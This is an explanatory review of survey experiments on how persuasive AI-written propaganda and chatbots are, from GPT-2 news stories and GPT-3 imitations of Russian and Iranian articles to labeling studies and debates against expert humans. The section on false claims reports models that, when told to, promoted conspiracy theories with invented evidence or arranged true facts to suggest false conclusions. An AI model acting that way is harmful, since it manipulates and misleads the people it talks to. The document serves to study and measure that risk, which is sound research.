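# Experimental studies of how persuasive AI-generated propaganda is

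## How persuasion is tested, and the first experiments on AI-written news

Covert propaganda is material meant to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it, usually a state. An influence operation is an organised campaign that produces such material and spreads it through websites, social media accounts and other channels. Since 2019, researchers have studied whether people believe such material when a language model writes it, and whether it changes their minds. A language model is an AI system that writes text by continuing or answering the text a user gives it, called the prompt.

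Writing propaganda used to take many people. Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as ordinary Americans online, employed about 400 people and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still dispute what effect it had. Other operators saved labour by posting the same message from many accounts or varying it with simple rules, but both methods are easy to spot. Foreign writers also struggled to sound local.

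A machine that produced endless fluent and varied text would remove much of that cost. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, made this a real possibility. OpenAI temporarily held back the full model to monitor how people used it, as Kreps and McCain recount in *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

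### Credibility and persuasion

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit respondents, usually online, assign them at random to read different texts or none, and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, politics and everything else, so any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the text. Suppose 40% of people who read nothing agree that a sanction is unjust, and 50% of those who read an article attacking it agree. The article then raised agreement by 10 percentage points. Without the group that read nothing, the researchers could still tell whether one article was more persuasive than another, but not whether either had changed anyone's mind. Some researchers instead ask the same people before and after reading. This requires fewer respondents, but people who see the same question twice may guess what the researchers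 hope to find.

Whichever comparison a study uses, respondents read the text that the researchers give them. This is called forced exposure. In daily life, most people would never see the text or would ignore it.

The choice of question matters as much as the choice of groups, because credibility and persuasion are different. Credibility is how believable or trustworthy readers say a text or its source is. Persuasion is how much the text changes their agreement with a claim or their view of a policy. A reader can believe a report about migrants without changing their opinion of immigration, or distrust a pamphlet and still come away thinking worse of its target. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, cite earlier research in which political messages rated higher in quality were not necessarily more persuasive.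 They conclude that researchers should measure persuasion directly.

The earliest work measured credibility. In May 2019, Zellers and colleagues presented Grover, a model built to write news articles, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They had people rate human and machine texts for style, content and overall trustworthiness. One pair consisted of a real article from Natural News, which they classed as propaganda, and a Grover version with the same headline, written in the style of the Huffington Post. Readers found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. These ratings did not show whether it would change a reader's opinion.

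### Three experiments with GPT-2

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, examined both questions in three experiments between July and October 2019. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and Kreps paid for the work from her own research funds. The respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of American adults, and Democrats were heavily over-represented.

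The first experiment used a May 2019 New York Times report on a news conference at which North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship, the Wise Honest. Kreps and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of the report and let it write the rest. They did this 20 times with each of three versions of the model, which had 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough gauge of its capacity). They chose the best three or four stories from each version by hand, discarding those with bad grammar, wrong facts or a wandering subject, as a propagandist with decent English and some spare time would do. About 500 respondents per model size read either the Times original or one of the chosen stories, and rated its credibility on a four-point scale.

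Between 60% and 72% of readers found the smallest model's stories credible, well below the share for the Times. Readers found the two larger models' stories about as credible as the newspaper's, and one of them more credible.

The stories, which Kreps and colleagues reproduce in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, are odder than those scores suggest. Each opens with the original Times sentences word for word, so readers were partly rating real journalism. The appendix also gives examples of errors that curation was supposed to remove. In one, a congressman chairs a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", and in another, DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, becomes the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors remained in the smallest model's stories that respondents read, yet a majority found those stories credible. Kreps and McCain observed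 more generally that readers could point to errors of grammar or fact and still conclude that a story was authentic. Some of this is surely because people skim paid surveys.

The comparison of model sizes is also flawed. Each size was tested in a separate survey on a different date. Readers were randomly assigned to stories within a survey but not to model sizes, so small differences between models could reflect differences between the groups of respondents.

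For their second experiment, with 1,506 respondents, Kreps and colleagues chose migrant caravans heading for the US border, a subject on which Americans already had firm opinions. They took one report each from the Huffington Post (left), the Associated Press (centre) and Fox News (right). Each came in three versions, giving nine groups in a 3 × 3 design: the original, a GPT-2 story that continued its first sentence, and the same GPT-2 story under a disclaimer. Two coders ranked 20 outputs of the largest model for quality, and the survey used only the top-ranked story, to represent the best case for a propagandist. Even so, the story built on the Associated Press opening ends, for no apparent reason, with a meeting held by the Ukrainian president and a statement from a Papandreou.

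The texts carried no outlet labels, yet partisans found their own side's reporting the most credible. Democrats rated the original Huffington Post report highest, and Republicans the Fox News one. The disclaimer lowered credibility in several groups. On the four-point scale, for example, one average among Democrats fell from 2.86 to 2.51 and one among Republicans from 3.00 to 2.53. In their summary, Kreps and colleagues add that Republicans were quick to accept the warning on the Huffington Post version, while Democrats did not rate the Fox version any lower because they had hardly believed it in the first place.

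Respondents gave much the same answers about immigration levels and the border wall whichever story they had read. Kreps and colleagues concluded that sounding credible is not the same as persuading, "at least not on the topics we studied".

A stronger qualification is needed, because every respondent read a story about migrants. Without a group that read nothing, the experiment could show whether one story moved opinion more than another, but not whether reading any of them moved it at all. The stories were also news reports that did not argue for a policy. The 1,506 respondents were split into nine groups of about 167, each with an average of about 78 Democrats and 47 Republicans, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest shift within one party. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, did find large effects when they tested GPT-3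 articles alongside real Russian and Iranian propaganda, but each of those articles argued for one specific claim, and the comparison group had read nothing on the topic.

### Uncurated text and the forecast about larger models

Hand-picking stories makes a model look better than it is, so in the third experiment no person chose them. Kreps and colleagues generated 300 stories with each model and used a short program to remove advertising lines, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences. They then drew 200 of each model's stories at random, and about 200 people per model each read a different one. Average scores on a credibility index built from several questions were 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest.

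Kreps and colleagues expected that still larger models would add little credibility, but their data give that forecast little support. The differences in average score are all small, but the rise from the middle model to the largest (0.21) is three times the rise from the smallest to the middle (0.07). Each story had only one reader, so a low score may reflect a bad story or a sceptical reader, and nobody in this experiment read a human-written article for comparison. A statistical test in the appendix, which compares the whole spread of scores, shows a very large gap between the smallest model and the other two, but no detectable gap between the 774-million and 1.5-billion models. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with averages only 0.07 apart for the smallest and middle models. It is therefore unclear how far the smallest model lagged and whether the gains from size were shrinking.

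Williams and colleagues ran a better test by including later models. They had 2,340 people in Britain label election disinformation as human-written or AI-written. The texts came from people and from 13 models, ranging from GPT-2 to systems of early 2024. Almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time. Meta's Llama 3 did best at 62%, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%, and some models passed as human more often than the human writers did. In a separate test of whether models would comply with requests to write election disinformation, the five oldest produced 83.5% of the incoherent or evasive replies.

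This does not refute the forecast outright, because text can pass as human without being credible. But it suggests that the forecast missed the improvement in ordinary output, the text an operator gets without sifting through 20 attempts. The best GPT-2 stories, chosen by hand, had already matched the Times and had little room to improve. Better ordinary output is a large gain for someone running a campaign at volume, even if the best story is no more believable than before. Kreps and McCain themselves thought that more capable generators such as GPT-3 would make the problem worse.

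### Whether readers can tell

Kreps and colleagues state in their abstract that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text", but none of their three surveys asked respondents whether a person or a machine had written the story. Respondents said how credible the story was and whether they would share it. In the third experiment, they also judged whether it was believable, accurate, clear and politically biased. The claim is inferred from similar credibility ratings, which are weak evidence because a reader may suspect that a machine wrote a story and still find it believable.

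Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people true and false tweets written by GPT-3 and by real users. The respondents did no better than chance at telling who had written them. They recognised GPT-3's false tweets as false slightly less often than human ones (89% against 92%), and its true tweets as true more often (84% against 72%).

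The conclusion holds for GPT-3 and later models, based on evidence that Kreps and colleagues did not have. Their data on GPT-2 show only that readers found its better stories about as believable as the newspaper's.

### Disclaimers, labels and disclosed intent

If readers cannot recognise AI-written news, a disclaimer could warn them. The one in the second GPT-2 experiment lowered credibility, but the result does not show how much the mention of AI contributed, because the disclaimer contained several other warnings. It began "This article might contain false or misleading information", suggested an intent to stir up anger, and told readers not to be fooled. It mentioned AI-generated content last, after doctored images, false attributions and statements out of context. Kreps and colleagues also did not put the disclaimer on a human-written story, which would have shown whether it makes people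 doubt whatever follows.

Later experiments test the effect of the AI label on its own. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. The sample was drawn at random from postal addresses, so it was far more representative than the usual online volunteers. Half the respondents saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so unfamiliarity may account for part of it. As in the GPT-2 study, everyone read an article, so the label may have left support unchanged because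 the article had not persuaded anyone.

Gallegos and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing persuasive messages. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write short arguments on four little-discussed policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes, and corrected the factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 Americans read one argument and rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. Some were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The researchers report in a 2025 preprint that support rose by an average of 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The label also made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought the message was, which conflicts with the British result.

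The comparison that matters for policy is between the AI label and no label. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96, so an AI label might cancel up to a fifth of the effect, but hardly more. This result applies to a flattering label on accurate, evidence-based text, and a bare "AI-generated" tag on a crude falsehood could work differently. Among older respondents, text labeled as AI-written persuaded less than text labeled as human-written, by about three points.

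Findings in the wider literature are less uniform. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a laboratory study of 40 readers, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) found that a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI reduced trust, while a one-line disclosure did not. The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment in which disclosure made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

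Labels seem to affect pictures differently from text. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). One plausible reason is that a photograph stops being evidence that something happened once the viewer knows a machine made it, while a written argument can be just as strong whoever wrote it.

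People seem to be less persuaded by a text when they know its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in July 2026, days before a European Union rule requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When the notice also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points. Participants also judged the campaign behind the bot more harshly.

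The setting limits how far this finding applies to propaganda articles. Participants had a conversation rather than reading a single message, and 98% to 99% of them in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. Readers of a covert article know neither its author nor its purpose, and its sponsor will not disclose either, so a platform or a government would have to find out and attach a notice. The 2019 disclaimer was a crude version of such a notice. It also hinted that someone wanted to make readers angry, which may have lowered credibility more than the words about AI did.

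## GPT-3 articles compared with real Russian and Iranian propaganda

The GPT-2 experiment on migrant caravans had no group that read nothing. In December 2021, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and four colleagues from Stanford ran a survey experiment that included one. They measured agreement with propaganda claims among people who had read nothing on the subject, people who had read real covert propaganda, and people who had read articles by GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. They published the results in February 2024 as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*

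### How the experiment worked

The researchers started with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They summarized each article's main claim in a one-sentence thesis statement. One was the false claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Three about Syria were that the United States had faked reports of a chemical attack to justify striking an air base, that it had attacked the country to control an oil-rich region, and that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies. The other two were that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and that sanctions on Iran and Russia had helped the United States control European businesses and governments.

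To generate each AI article and its headline, the team gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that contained its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style and structure. The team kept three articles per topic, 18 in all, and discarded outputs only if they were much shorter or longer than the human-written articles. Unlike Kreps and colleagues in their first two experiments, the team did not select articles for quality.

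The psychology writer Tom Stafford reprints one of the drone articles in a newsletter review that shares the paper's title, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* According to the article's headline, 80% of American drone attacks target civilians. The article then gives two inconsistent figures for the average death toll, seven people a month and four a week. Stafford calls the writing grammatical but a bit clunky.

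Lucid, a survey company, recruited American adults to match the population by region and demographic group. After excluding people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, the researchers had 8,221 respondents. Each respondent rated the thesis statements for four of the six topics, chosen at random, without reading about them. They then read articles on the other two topics, only one of which was about Syria, and rated those thesis statements too.

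### The results

Among respondents who read no article, 24.4% agreed or strongly agreed with the thesis statement. The share was 47.4% among those who read real propaganda, a rise of 23.0 percentage points, and 43.5% among those who read a GPT-3 article, a rise of 19.1. The effect of the GPT-3 articles was therefore 83% of the effect of the real propaganda (19.1 ÷ 23.0). The table gives the same calculation for three ways a person might help the model.

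| What respondents read | Agreed | Rise over no article (points) | Share of the real propaganda's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | – | – |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

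Curation was the lightest form of human help. Someone read all 18 articles and dropped the two in which neither the headline nor the text made the claim in the thesis statement. Judging from the averages, these two scored about 19 points below the other GPT-3 articles on their topics, so they probably had almost no effect. Anyone who can read English can remove such articles in a few minutes.

Editing the prompts took a little more work. The real propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so Goldstein and colleagues corrected the English in the example articles. They also replaced the excerpt from the original article with their own thesis statement. They made these edits to represent a campaign with a fluent English speaker on its staff.

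The effects were similar across demographic groups, political leanings, news habits and time spent on social media. This is unusual for political messages and suggests that these topics did not divide Americans along party lines.

### Whether agreement means belief

Stafford praises the study's rigour because the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, recorded where they departed from it, and shared their data and all the articles. He is 90% sure that he would get the same result if he repeated the experiment. But he doubts that the result shows persuasion in any strong sense, because the researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with a claim after showing them an article that stated it. Someone with no stake in the matter might think the claim could be true simply because they had just read it.

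Agreement seems to have risen only when an article made the intended claim, which two articles did not. The pattern fits this reading, but it fits real persuasion just as well. The order of the survey may have added to the problem, because respondents rated four statements before reading anything and could probably guess what they would be asked after each article.

Still, a reader can defer to a text and also believe it. People learn most of what they know about distant wars by accepting what they read, and a propagandist would be content with that. Respondents also did not simply repeat the claim, since more than half of those who read real propaganda did not agree with it. Of the 75.6% who would not have agreed without an article, about three in ten came to agree after reading one (23.0 ÷ 75.6), assuming that no article turned a reader against the claim.

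The experiment cannot show how firmly readers held the new belief. They lost nothing by agreeing, and the researchers did not ask whether the claim changed readers' views of sanctions or of American policy in Syria. Stafford also wonders whether readers would have bet on their answers or voted differently.

Goldstein and colleagues also did not test whether the effect lasted. At the end of the survey, they told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. This was the right thing to do, but it meant that surveying the same people later could not cleanly measure the articles' lasting effect.

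Evidence on how long persuasion lasts in other formats is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of political conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. OpenAI's tests in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) found almost no effect a week after participants talked to the model or listened to its audio clips. Neither result shows how quickly the effect of a 200-word article fades, but both suggest that much of the 19-point effect would have faded within a month.

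### Whether the comparison with human propaganda is fair

The choice of thesis statement may have favoured GPT-3. Several of the original articles made more than one point, and the researchers had to decide which was the propagandist's main one. They then gave GPT-3 the sentences that made this point and measured how much respondents agreed with a cleaned-up version of them. If they chose wrongly, GPT-3 was prompted to argue for the statement that respondents rated, while the propagandist had mainly been arguing for something else. The problem is worse with the edited prompts, which gave GPT-3 the exact sentence that respondents later rated.

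Goldstein and colleagues raise this objection and respond by comparing the articles on four other questions: whether the article was trustworthy, whether it aimed to report facts or to convince, whether it was well written, and whether the author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the real propaganda on all four.

The results on credibility and style mean that GPT-3's articles would not stand out among the propaganda already online. They do not resolve the objection, though, because they do not measure persuasion, and an article can read well while arguing for the wrong thing. A better check would have been to ask people outside the team to identify each article's main point, or to measure agreement with every claim in the originals.

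The objection affects only the comparison between GPT-3 and the human writers. Even if the researchers misjudged every original article, GPT-3's articles raised agreement with their assigned claims by 19.1 points. Editing the prompts raised agreement from 43.5% to 46.4%, but the researchers changed the example articles and the statement of the main point together, so either change could be responsible.

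The results also don't establish that GPT-3 matched the real propaganda. The paper says that GPT-3 was "as persuasive as the original propaganda" once the two failed articles were removed, because the remaining gap of 1.8 points was not statistically significant. Chance could explain a gap that size, but a real difference could too. If the 16,442 readings were spread evenly over 42 articles (six originals and 18 from each kind of prompt), about 390 people read each one, which gives a rough margin of error on the gap of a little over two points either way. Curated GPT-3 articles could then have been anywhere from about four points less persuasive than the originals to very slightly more persuasive. For someone running a campaign, the savings on writers would outweigh even a four-point shortfall.

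The 52.7% figure warrants more caution because the researchers used the same survey answers to select the articles and to score them. They took the article with the highest agreement on each topic and averaged those scores. Some of these articles will have ranked first partly by luck. Stafford concludes that the result means nothing, since discarding the weaker articles is bound to raise the average.

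He is right about the method but overstates the problem. With about 390 readers per article, luck would inflate the score of the best of three GPT-3 articles by roughly two points at most, and their lead over the real propaganda was 5.3 points. The more serious flaw is that GPT-3 had three attempts at each topic while the human writers had one. The best of three human articles might have scored just as well.

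A propagandist would also need to identify the most persuasive draft. The researchers did this using hundreds of survey responses per article, and an editor reading three drafts might choose a different one. They suggest that a campaign could crowdsource the choice, which is feasible but takes more than minimal effort. *The Disinformation Machine* (2024), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, obscures this step by attributing the figure of nearly 53% to editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point. The paper reports no figure for that combination.

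The real propaganda was a weak benchmark. Only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy, and 52.4% thought it was well written. Matching it shows that GPT-3 could do the job these campaigns were already doing, but not that it could compete with a skilled writer. In their September 2024 policy brief, also called *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues call for comparisons with expert human writers. The six articles are a small sample of what Russia and Iran produce. Researchers rather than propagandists also operated GPT-3, a limitation that *Generative propaganda* later addressed with articles from a real Russian-linked website.

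### A lower bound or an upper bound

Goldstein and colleagues say in the paper that their estimates "may represent a lower bound" on how persuasive language models could be relative to human propagandists. In the policy brief, they say more firmly that the experiment "likely underestimates" the models' potential. Their reasons are that newer models write better than GPT-3 and that respondents read only one article per topic, whereas a campaign could show people many versions of the same story. Varied wording would also make the articles seem to come from independent authors and make them harder to trace to one source.

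The first reason is plausible, but better writing may not be much more persuasive. *GPT-4o System Card* reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a much stronger model than GPT-3. Its articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, and were more persuasive in only three of twelve cases. GPT-4o may still be much more persuasive than GPT-3, because the professionals' articles were a higher standard of comparison than the Russian and Iranian ones. But these results do not suggest that persuasiveness rises as quickly as a model's other abilities.

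The argument from repetition is stronger, since people tend to find a claim more believable when they see it again. But this experiment did not test repetition, and people who follow a subject closely enough to see many such articles are also more likely to come across a rebuttal.

The figure is more likely to overstate real influence than to understate it, mainly because respondents had no choice about seeing the articles. If one person in a thousand saw a GPT-3 article, and it affected them as much as it affected the respondents, agreement across the population would rise by about 0.02 points. The figure may also be too high because the researchers excluded inattentive people, showed respondents no opposing article, and asked for their opinions immediately.

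The topics also favoured persuasion. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that people may know little about these foreign policy issues, and that propaganda would probably change opinions less on a question like which candidate to choose in a two-party election. His co-author Michael Tomz replied, in effect, that even small effects could matter in a close election.

The two descriptions are compatible. The 19.1 points may well be both a lower bound on how much a language model can shift a willing reader's opinion of an obscure claim and far more than a campaign would achieve among the public.

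### Why the GPT-2 experiment found no change

The GPT-3 articles had a large effect, whereas the abstract of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* says the GPT-2 stories did "little to change individuals' policy views". These findings conflict less than they seem to, and the results on the border wall, a topic in both studies, explain why.

Kreps and colleagues asked whether respondents favoured or opposed a major expansion of the US-Mexico border wall. They report in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* that Republicans strongly supported it and Democrats opposed it, whichever story they had read. By 2019, views on the wall were closely tied to party loyalty, and a few paragraphs about a caravan were unlikely to change them. Goldstein and colleagues asked whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall. Few Americans probably had a view on that, and a Democrat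 could believe it and still oppose the wall.

One study asked about a familiar policy and the other about an obscure fact, so comparing them can't show whether familiarity or the type of question matters more. Gallegos and colleagues found that AI-written messages did raise support for policies, but they had chosen policies on which people had weak prior views, because differences in persuasion are easiest to detect there. AI-written text can therefore change policy attitudes as well as factual beliefs, which suggests that familiarity and party loyalty are the bigger obstacles.

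The results also conflict partly because the studies used different comparison groups. Kreps and colleagues compared only people who had read different texts. If Goldstein and colleagues had done the same, they would have found the 3.9-point gap between GPT-3 and the real propaganda but missed the rise of about 20 points that both produced. With groups as small as those in the caravan experiment, even the 3.9-point gap could not have been distinguished from chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two groups is more than ten points.

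The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 probably explains much less. The original news reports about the caravans changed opinions no more than GPT-2's versions did, so better prose alone would not have produced a difference. The GPT-3 articles argued for a claim, which may have mattered more. Neither experiment tested whether a human- or machine-written article arguing for or against the wall itself would have changed the opinions of partisans who already had a view on it.

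## Experiments with newer models, and whether the effects hold outside surveys

The 19-point effect comes from articles written by GPT-3, which is long obsolete. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models. In some experiments people read a single message, as they would an article or a post. In others they talked with a chatbot, which is less like propaganda but has produced the most striking results.

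### Single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and his colleagues compared single political messages written by 24 models. They found that as models grew, each further increase in size added less persuasive power. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the most advanced models in the comparison were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2024.

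The pattern may have held for at least one later model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some British participants read a message written by a model and others talked with the model. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points (41%) further on a 100-point scale than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Dividing each difference in points by its percentage gives the effect of the messages alone, about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. This rough comparison gives no sign that the larger model wrote more persuasive messages.

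*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Researchers use standard deviations to compare studies with different rating scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of one standard deviation moves someone from the middle of the group past about 34% of the others, while a shift of 0.02 moves them past fewer than 1%.

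One of the seven studies, by Bai and colleagues (2025), tested whether short messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 changed support for policies. Hölbling and colleagues count it among the studies in which AI text did at least as well as human text.

The average is of little use for judging newer models. Of the seven single-message comparisons in the pool, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and two used GPT-4. The five comparisons with conversations used GPT-4 or later Claude models, so the pool cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of talking to it. Hölbling and colleagues calculate that model, format and topic together explain 82% of the variation between results, though some of that may be chance because they had only twelve results to fit.

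The GPT-3 experiment is also the only propaganda study in the pool, which covers work up to May 2025. It found that GPT-3's articles had 83% of the effect of the Russian and Iranian originals. The large experiments that Hackenburg, Chen, Costello and Kalla have published since then did not use real state propaganda as a benchmark, so they don't provide a comparable figure for a recent model.

### Conversations with AI and with experts

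*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test against skilled humans, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which one they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

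| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 human debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

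Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to the speed and quantity of its information. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI replied in under a second with 294 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by just over half as much.

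The researchers imposed the limit at random, so the result is good evidence that length and speed together produce the lead. Because the limit changed both, the experiment can't separate their effects. The evidence for the role of factual claims in particular is correlational. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs, probably doesn't contradict this, although it may seem to. An instruction to be brief halved the AI's word count and cut its claims by about a third, to 17.7, without detectably weakening the effect. Only an instruction to avoid evidence and reasoned argument detectably weakened it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the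 same amount. On that relationship, losing a third of the claims should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is probably too little for the conspiracy experiment to detect.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that instructing a model to persuade with information does not always help. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 and made little difference to the three models tested alongside it. They also found that chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, so the comparison is partly between a long argument and a short one.

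Party loyalty still limits how far a conversation can shift voters' opinions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes an experiment in which American voters talked with a bot for about six minutes. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Donald Trump. In the British study, conversations about policy issues had moved opinion by about ten points. This fits Goldstein's expectation that propaganda would have less effect in a two-party election.

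### False claims, accuracy instructions and corrections

Propagandists often need a model to argue for something untrue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points), so its safeguards made no detectable difference.

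An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest it still raised belief, though less than without the instruction, largely by arranging true statements to suggest a false conclusion. Fact-checking each claim in such a text separately may therefore turn up no errors.

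A state operator would not give a model that instruction, so it protects the public only if developers build it in. Costello and colleagues found that one developer had done something similar. They told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points, respectively.

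Corrections worked well. After the version without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and addressed the exact claims participants had just read. People who read a covert propaganda article seldom get such a correction.

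### From chatbots to articles and posts

AI's wins over debaters and canvassers are a poor guide to how it would do against people who write propaganda. AI won by producing more text in a live exchange, whereas someone writing an article has no partner waiting for a reply and can take a day to collect the same facts. At equal length and speed, AI and the coached debaters tied, so AI-written articles should be about as persuasive as competent human ones. The single-message studies also suggest this.

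Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself persuades more than reading. The British study found an advantage of 41% to 52%, but Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interaction with an AI added little to a single generic message. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), a news report on their work, every version moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the researchers had checked that all versions made the same basic claims. Matching the claims may explain the conflict, since a conversation probably persuades more when it lets the model add facts. An article, unlike a post of one or two sentences, could include many of those facts from the start.

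People probably also fail to notice falsehoods when they read articles. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, the share of a conversation partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People reading an article have more time to check it, but few are likely to.

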